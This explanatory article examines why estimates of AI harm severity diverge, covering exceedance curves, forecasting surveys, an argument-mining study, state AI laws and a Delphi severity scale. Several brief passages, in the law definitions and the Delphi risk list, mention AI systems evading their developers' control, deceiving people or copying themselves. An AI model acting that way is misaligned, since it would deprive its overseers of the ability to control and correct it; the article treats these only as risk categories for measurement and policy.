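# Disagreement about how severe AI harms will be, and how to measure it

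## Agreeing that a harm is bad and disagreeing about how bad

Artificial intelligence (AI) can put people out of work, make fraud cheaper, fail inside a power grid or help someone build a biological weapon, and some researchers think it could cause human extinction. Governments, companies and research institutes try to estimate how large these harms will be because the answer affects what they should spend and what they should forbid. The estimates differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, starts with the estimates of two prominent researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

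Neither of them thinks extinction would be acceptable, so they agree about direction. Direction means whether an outcome is good or bad, or whether AI makes it more or less likely. Severity means how much harm an outcome does if it happens, in deaths, money or another stated unit. People can agree that an outcome is bad and still differ a hundredfold on its severity, or on how likely it is. The everyday question "how bad is the risk from AI?" combines direction, severity and likelihood.

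### The parts of an estimate

International safety standards define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI, combining the likelihood of events that AI causes or exacerbates with the severity of their consequences. Estimating risk this way requires at least five judgments.

A probability of harm means little unless the event and the period are specified. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming the user. Over a million independent conversations in a year, the chance that at least one does serious harm is about 63%. Two people who quote 0.0001% and 63% may therefore agree about how risky the chatbot is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that under the European Union's AI law, the same system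 can look low-risk or high-risk depending on which event the assessor has in mind.

Measuring the size of a harm requires a unit, and often more than one. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which risk analysts still build on, treats damage as having several dimensions when an accident both kills people and damages property. How long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed also matter. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a flooded wetland. The flooded area is easy to measure, but the area alone can misstate the damage because the land may recover quickly or slowly.

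People who expect the same number of deaths can still disagree widely about how much of the harm AI will cause. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the mid-2026 round of a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The survey asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others saw the non-AI routes as substantial dangers in their own right.

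The last part is the moral weight of the loss, for instance whether a death counts the same whoever dies.

These parts roughly multiply together, so moderate disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement overall. Two people who differ by a factor of 2.5 on each of the five parts, always in the same direction, end up about a hundredfold apart.

### Expected harm and the exceedance curve

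The usual way to combine probability and size is expected harm: the sum, over possible outcomes, of each one's probability times its severity. For outcomes numbered 1 to n, with probabilities p and severities x:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring and regulating AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. The TU Delft chapter gives an example with two possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year; the other would kill 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, for a total of 0.2.

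The sum is correct, but it makes the two accidents look interchangeable. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence rather than probability *times* consequence. They argued that a single number is not enough to convey a risk, and that a whole curve is needed. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes a practical problem: nobody can tell from the expected value alone whether many small accidents or a few enormous ones account for it.

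The curve they had in mind is now often called an exceedance curve. For each level of harm, it gives the probability that the harm will be at least that large. To build one, an analyst lists scenarios that cannot happen together, orders them from mildest to worst, and adds up the probabilities from the worst end:

R(x) = the sum of pᵢ over every scenario i whose severity xᵢ is at least x

In the textbook case, the chance of at least 10 deaths is 0.011 and the chance of at least 100 is 0.001. Above 100, the curve drops to zero. The area under the curve is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2, which is the same expected harm as before. The curve also shows how much of that harm comes from events of different sizes. The far end of the curve, which covers the least likely and most harmful events, is called the tail.

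Any list of scenarios leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a final row, "other", for scenarios the analyst hadn't thought of, so that people could argue about its probability. With a technology as new as AI, two people might disagree mainly about that row.

Kaplan and Garrick also held that risk depends on the observer. Their example was a rattlesnake that someone had put in a man's mailbox in Los Angeles. The man would have thought it safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have thought it very risky. They defined probability as a measure of a person's state of knowledge, and held that people with the same total knowledge ought to assign the same probabilities. On that view, if two people's curves keep differing, they know different things or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

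### A worked example

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a 10% chance of an AI accident that kills at least 50 people. They disagree only about how likely higher death tolls are.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with at least 50 deaths | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a million deaths, given such an accident | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overall chance of a million deaths | 0.1% | 0.001% |
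| Expected deaths from that tier | 1,000 | 10 |

Ana and Ben would agree on a survey about accidents with at least 50 deaths, whether it asked for a yes or no or for a percentage. If every smaller accident kills 100 people, those accidents add about 10 expected deaths to each forecast. Total expected deaths are then roughly 1,010 for Ana, nearly all from the tail, and roughly 20 for Ben, half from the tail.

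The Forecasting Research Institute set a low threshold for harm when it asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters look slightly more worried than the experts. But the death of a tenth of humanity would be more than ten million times as many deaths as 50, and the answers don't show how anyone spreads probability across that range.

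In an earlier project, in 2023, the same institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, by the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The institute had recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not represent experts and superforecasters at large. It does show that superforecasters can consider the most extreme harms very unlikely, whatever they expect of less severe ones.

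### Ratios and differences

The gap between 20% and 0.12% is just under 20 percentage points, almost the same as the gap between 80% and 60%. But 20% is about 167 times 0.12%, while 80% is only a third more than 60%. Subtraction is even more misleading for Ana and Ben. The probabilities they give for a million deaths differ by 0.099 of a percentage point, which looks negligible, yet Ana expects a hundred times as many deaths from that tier as Ben does.

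Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so ratios are a good way to compare estimates. If Ana's probability and estimated death toll are each ten times Ben's, her expected harm is a hundred times his, and the ratios show how much each factor contributes to the gap. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, these contributions add. Engineers commonly draw exceedance curves with both axes logarithmic so that frequent small accidents and rare huge ones fit on one page.

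Ratios are the better tool for finding out where two people disagree, but whoever must pay for a harm still needs the total in ordinary units. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) made this point about jury awards in *Assessing Punitive Damages*. They objected that "defendants and plaintiffs live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars," though they granted that the logarithms of awards are fairly predictable. Ratios also don't work when someone answers zero, and they mislead near certainty. A 99% chance of harm is only a tenth higher than a 90% chance, but it cuts the chance of escape from 10% to 1%.

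### The podcast study

A ratio can show where people disagree but not why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the reasons in arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has hosted many leading AI researchers and executives. The first version, which INSEAD's page for the paper summarizes, sorted the premises of each argument into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A September 2026 revision splits the factual premises into present facts and forecasts, and calls the moral ones evaluative. For example, the claim that superintelligence will arrive gradually is a forecast, and the claim that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages the way a spam filter does is a causal premise.

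The corpus runs from April 2018 to March 2026 and covers nearly all of episodes 1 to 493. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, carried out each step separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and made the final decision. The models summarized what each guest had said about AI and broke the summaries into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. They labeled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Within each topic, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the premises that conflicted and marked a conflict as a root if it did not depend on any other.

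On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs of optimist and pessimist conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 37% of the 2,358 pairs on jobs. One person could therefore consistently hold both conclusions in most of the pairs on jobs, as one would expect if the labels captured little more than tone.

The table gives each type's share of root clashes. The number in brackets is that type's share of all the premises in the paired arguments, which is the share of root clashes to expect if clashes fell at random.

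| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Present fact | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definition | 4% (5%) | 0% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

Koçak and colleagues describe the split over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as an artifact whose makers can shape it and leave out the drive to dominate, while pessimists see a process that produces capabilities beyond what people can foresee. The two sides also disagree about whether history is a guide to AI's effect on jobs. Optimists point out that earlier automation created new work, and pessimists reply that AI extends automation to thinking itself, so new jobs may not replace the lost ones this time.

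LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, don't dispute the value of what would be lost. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures holds for a disaster that allows no second try. The last two questions are about reversibility.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is reassuring about the extraction. But they worked from summaries written by models, and they did not check the sorting of clashes by type, where the models agreed less. On existential risk, both worker models found the same conflict 74% of the time and agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. The researchers had also tuned their instructions to this corpus through repeated testing.

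In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) redid 37 text-labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then ran the statistical tests a researcher would run on the labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, most often when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. That rate may not apply here, because those tasks were simpler than taking arguments apart and models have improved since, but a result near the threshold still calls for more caution. Modest labeling errors would not erase the shortage of clashes over present facts on existential risk, which is about 20 percentage points (95% interval 16 to 24). They might erase the excess of causal clashes on jobs, because its interval starts at 0.4 points.

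The finding on values is less secure than it looks. On existential risk, clashes over values are rare among the root disagreements, but they make up 16% of all clashes, almost exactly their share of the premises. Speakers also left 42.5% of the evaluative premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Finally, the study counts clashes without measuring how much each one affects an estimate. It would give ten causal disagreements that barely shift an estimate ten times the weight of one disagreement over values that moves it a hundredfold.

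How often people clash over values also depends on the topic. Hardly anyone defends extinction or mass unemployment, so both sides of those debates start by agreeing that the outcome would be bad. Debates about AI companionship lack that starting agreement, and values made up a larger share of the clashes there than chance would predict. With only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, though, the excess is not statistically significant. People can also disagree over values when they discuss jobs in detail. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree partly about whether the gains will spread on their own and partly about what is owed to the people hurt by a change that is good on average.

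Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 adversarial collaboration as support because it also traced disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute organized the collaboration's findings around four hypotheses: poor engagement, short-term expectations, long-term expectations and general worldview. This support is weaker than it seems, because none of the hypotheses was about moral values and the two sides were disagreeing about the probability of an outcome they both dreaded.

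Even a moral consensus would not make severity estimates converge. For *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein gave product-injury cases to 899 people eligible for jury service. Respondents of different races, sexes, incomes, ages and education levels largely agreed on how to rank the cases by outrageousness and by the punishment deserved, but they disagreed widely on dollar amounts. The researchers attributed this to the dollar scale having no upper limit, which usually makes judgments vary more. Exxon paid for the research, and it covered only one kind of lawsuit. But deaths and dollars lost to AI are also measured on scales with no upper limit, and podcast guests seldom have to estimate either.

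## How surveys, laws and companies define a catastrophe

Surveys and laws usually set a threshold for harm, such as 50 deaths, and address only whether harm will pass it. The thresholds differ enormously, and some documents give none. In one of the World Economic Forum's annual surveys of professional risk managers, nearly two-thirds of respondents expected an "elevated chance of global catastrophes" within ten years. CNN's *The people paid to spot risks see high chance of 'global catastrophe'* pointed out that the Forum's report did not define the term, so one respondent could have had a deep recession in mind and another a nuclear war.

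### One panel, two thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel about two very different levels of harm. Its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects written reasons along with numerical answers. Wave 9, the source of the mid-2026 figures above, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

The low threshold, described above, was at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance. The high threshold was an AI-related catastrophe that, within five years, kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Participants forecast the chance of this in two hypothetical worlds. In the slow world, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid world, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

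| Catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the same three weeks, one panel of experts gave a 62% chance of serious harm from AI by 2050 and a 1% chance of catastrophe by then if progress is slow. A journalist could truthfully report either figure alone, and readers who saw both reports might think they came from opposing groups of experts.

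The probability also depends on the date. Assuming that an event above the low threshold happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying those figures by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the gap between the slow and rapid worlds as a partial measure of the risk that rapid progress adds. It is only partial because a forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or a more intense race between countries, and some of the extra risk would come from those changes.

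### Reading a curve from two points

The two thresholds are two points on an exceedance curve. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, roughly 16 million times as many as 50. Yet with rapid progress, the median probability by 2050 falls only from 62% to 5%, about twelvefold. If the curve were a straight line with both axes logarithmic, its steepness would be:

log(62 ÷ 5) ÷ log(820,000,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 1.09 ÷ 7.21 ≈ 0.15

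At that steepness, each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the probability by only about 30%. With slow progress the steepness is about 0.25, and each tenfold increase lowers the probability by about 44%. A disaster ten times as deadly but only 30% less likely adds seven times as much to expected deaths, so on these views almost all the expected deaths come from the deadliest disasters.

The curve may not be a straight line, though. A 5% chance of at least 820 million deaths implies at least 41 million expected deaths, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. If the curve instead stayed near 62% almost all the way to 820 million, expected deaths would be about 508 million, even without counting any deaths beyond that number. Two people could therefore give identical answers to both LEAP questions and differ twelvefold in the deaths they expect. The answers also don't distinguish a catastrophe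 that kills a tenth of humanity from one that kills everybody, so expected deaths could differ by up to another factor of ten. Asking about 10 million deaths, or about extinction, would narrow the range of expected deaths more than asking a larger panel the same two questions.

The medians also only approximate one person's curve, because the expert in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. The 62% is not specific to either the slow or the rapid world, and some of it may reflect a cyberattack in which nobody dies, since $100 billion in damage is enough to pass the low threshold. When the Forecasting Research Institute estimated AI's share of catastrophic risk, it avoided mismatched medians by calculating each respondent's ratio and then taking the median of those ratios. The same calculation across the two thresholds would show how steep individual experts' curves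 are.

### Whether a smaller disaster would bring protection in time

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected governments to treat smaller disasters as warnings and impose protective rules.

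A made-up example shows how much this belief can matter. Suppose that if nobody responded to warnings, the chance of a catastrophe would be 5%, and that in four cases out of five a smaller disaster would come first as a warning. If governments then prevented three-quarters of the catastrophes that had a warning, the chance would fall to 2%. If they prevented only a tenth of those, it would be 4.6%. Even perfect responses would leave a 1% chance, because a fifth of the catastrophes would come without a warning. To forecast a chance well below 1%, an optimist also has to believe that a warning nearly always comes, or that the danger was small to begin with.

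Governments may also restrict AI systems before any deaths occur. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about three times the 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031 implied by the experts' other answers. Those who expected an early restriction cited the AI company Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action.

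On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive didn't meet the survey question's terms because Anthropic had already released the models. It is some evidence that a government will act before 50 people die. It is weaker evidence that rules would stop a much larger disaster, because that would depend on how long the rules took and whether the next danger resembled the last.

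### Fifty people in American state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, uses almost the same number of people as LEAP's low threshold. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

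- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

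These conditions greatly change what "50 people" means. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Suppose an AI system miscalculates the load on a power grid and 200 hospital patients die in the blackout. That passes LEAP's threshold, but if the system was supervised and made a mistake, it fits none of the three routes in California's law. The law would also exclude a lawful US military strike that relied on AI. Other events would meet California's definition but not LEAP's. For example, an unsupervised frontier model might do $5 billion in damage through a cyberattack, far short of LEAP's $100 billion, or a model might evade control and seriously injure 60 people without killing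 any.

The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up across many incidents. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, but many separate crimes made up that total, and each would have to pass $1 billion to count.

New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in which "critical harm" began at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has California's 50-person threshold, three routes and exclusions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier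 AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition virtually identical to the other two.

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also started at 100. How much the difference matters depends on how steeply the probability of passing the threshold falls as the threshold rises. On the flat line through LEAP's two medians, halving the threshold from 100 to 50 raises that probability by only 11% to 19% in relative terms. If small accidents are much more common than large ones, the probability falls more steeply in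 this range, and halving the threshold could double it. Either way, which disasters count probably depends more on the list of routes than on the choice between 50 and 100.

None of the three laws bans a model for passing the threshold. The definition mainly determines which risks companies must assess and write about. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management, making them disclose the evidence for it, and giving public bodies the power to check. Developers must also report some incidents that cause much less harm than the threshold. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and the model injures one person, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York.

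California's law also requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The review must cover the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model. AGORA's copy of the text does not list catastrophic risk among the terms for review.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The European Union's AI Act instead defines systemic risk partly by whether it has a significant impact on the Union's market and whether harm can spread at scale, without specifying a number of deaths. Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a company normally defines its own measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what its model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must then justify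 how it uses those tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The code fixes levels only for reporting. A company must report within 10 days of learning that its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one person's death. It has two days if the result was a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission began enforcing the Act's rules on August 2, 2026, and its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, still refers companies to the code.

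SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish the capability thresholds they use. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Estimating deaths from it requires assumptions about how many people would try to make the weapon, how many would succeed and how many people would die. Two companies with the same threshold could therefore expect very different amounts of harm from a model that passes it.

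Some companies have also given figures for harm, far higher than 50 people. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used similar figures for "severe harm". If a model posed a material risk of an incident that killed 200 people by one of the routes listed in California's law, the risk would be catastrophic under that law, but the harm would be below what OpenAI's framework called severe.

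| Source | People | Money | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident by one of three routes |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Virtually the same | Virtually the same | Virtually the same |
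| EU code of practice (2025) | No general figure; one death requires a report | No general figure | Systemic risks, in tiers that each company defines |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm from capabilities that OpenAI tracks |
| LEAP, low threshold | At least 50 dead | $100 billion | An AI-driven event before the end of 2050 |
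| LEAP, high threshold | More than 10% of humanity dead | None | AI-related deaths within five years |

Definitions that use the same dollar figure can differ widely in the number of people harmed. LEAP's low threshold pairs $100 billion with 50 deaths, while *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, pairs the same sum with a million. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others.

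Some harms don't fit in either column. If AI progresses rapidly, LEAP's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This could happen without any event that kills 50 people. Someone who cares most about political freedom might be very worried about AI and still give low estimates on every question about deaths.

### Small changes to a question about extinction

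Wording can change survey answers even when the threshold is the same. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

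The answers are inconsistent if taken literally. Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by all routes together. The group's 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so chance is a less convincing explanation. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The doubling exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The mean answers were 16.2% and 19.4%, only about a fifth apart. A third version added "within the next 100 years" and again had a median of 5%. Either most respondents thought the danger would come within a century if it came at all, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

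These answers also don't belong on the same curve as LEAP's. Only AI Impacts would count an outcome in which humans lost all power over their future but stayed alive, and only LEAP would count a catastrophe that killed a billion people but left the survivors to rebuild. The 2023 adversarial collaboration defined existential catastrophe as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. It left out permanent dystopia because its organizers struggled to write a satisfactory test for whether one had occurred. Questions about the worst outcomes often become questions about deaths because deaths are easier to count.

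### Reading "unlikely" when the outcome is terrible

Many risk assessments use words such as "unlikely" or "possible" instead of numbers. Psychologists have found that people read these words differently depending on what the words describe. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, had people put numbers on probability words in statements about medical conditions. People chose higher numbers for more serious conditions, but also for conditions they thought were common, which complicates the result because serious conditions are often rarer. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, designed experiments to separate severity from rarity and still found that people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

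One explanation is that people try to avoid the worse mistake. Underestimating the chance of a deadly flood is worse than overestimating it, so a reader who hears that the flood is "unlikely" may choose a probability toward the upper end of what the word allows. Neither study was about AI, and the effect may not be the same size for human extinction as for floods or illnesses.

The effect could still distort AI risk assessments. The European Commission's code accepts estimates given as a grid, with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The grid is meant to keep probability and severity separate, but readers who take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability because the impact is high count severity twice. If an engineer writes "unlikely" to mean 1% and a reader understands it as 10%, they will seem to agree. The code also allows numerical ranges in the grid, which remove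 the problem.

American state laws leave similar room for interpretation, since they refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk without giving a minimum probability. An official might consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of 60 deaths immaterial and the same chance of a million deaths obviously material. Requiring less probability for more severe harms may be sensible policy, but two officials who differ over whether a risk is "material" might be disagreeing about its probability, its severity, or how much probability the law requires.

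### Fixing the question before comparing answers

It helps to restate two estimates as answers to the same question before treating them as a disagreement. Both should use the same unit, threshold and date, and require AI to have played the same part.

Surveys need separate questions about deaths and financial losses. When a question joins them with "or", as LEAP's low threshold does, one person thinking of a massacre and another thinking of a financial disaster can both answer 60% even though they are forecasting different events. Deaths and serious injuries need separate questions for the same reason.

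The threshold should specify a number and whether it covers deaths in one incident, in one year, or over five years. Asking about several thresholds is better than asking about one, because the answers show how each person's probability estimate changes with severity. The deadline should be a calendar date, and if the answer depends on how fast AI progresses, everyone should answer for the same scenario.

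AI's causal role is the hardest part to define. One forecast gave a 25% chance of AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. A commenter in *Asteroid impact*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that the forecast might come true if self-driving cars replaced most human drivers and were a thousand times safer. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so cars a thousand times safer would still kill about 1,200. People who count only the deaths AI causes would see a disaster, while people who subtract the deaths it prevents would see one of the largest improvements in public safety in history.

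Counting only single incidents would exclude the self-driving cars, but it would also exclude every harm that accumulates. A stricter causal test also helps, under which an event counts only if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the AI system. This excludes a bombing whose planner used a chatbot to fix the spelling in a letter. Forecasters can still have a worthwhile factual disagreement about whether a terrorist would have found the same instructions in a library.

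A question that fixes all four might read: "What is the probability that, before the end of 2050, a single event kills at least 1,000 people within a year and would not have happened without an AI system?" Each person then answers it again for a million deaths and for a tenth of humanity. A person's answers should never rise with the death toll, because any event that kills a million people also kills at least 1,000.

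## Rating AI harms on a shared severity scale

Deaths, dollars and lost freedoms have no common unit, so comparing many AI risks requires a scale that covers all of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and paired $100 billion in losses with a million deaths. This Delphi study asked 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025 and was published in June 2026.

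### The panel and its task

The researchers emailed people in their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited by email or on a colleague's nomination, 163 completed the survey, which suggests that about 40% of the panel came through the networks or the form. People qualified if they had two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

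The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from biased decisions and leaked data to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which are below. The other seven are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, discrimination, violations of human and civil rights, and loss of privacy.

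| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
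| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risk, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce that risk.

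Having experts spread points across severity levels is better than asking for a single rating from 1 to 5, because adding up each expert's points from the catastrophic end gives a rough exceedance curve for each risk.

In the October and November rounds, the experts could revise their answers after seeing histograms of the panel's answers and reading each other's anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save effort, which also made keeping those answers the easiest option.

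### What the panel expected by 2030

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
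| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems.

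With pragmatic mitigations, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. The other 19 risks were between 5% and 10%.

Experts used the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so these probabilities cover outcomes such as $100 billion in losses or a global loss of privacy, as well as a million deaths. Readers also can't combine the 18 probabilities, because the risks overlap heavily. A bioweapon designed with AI, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from their results.

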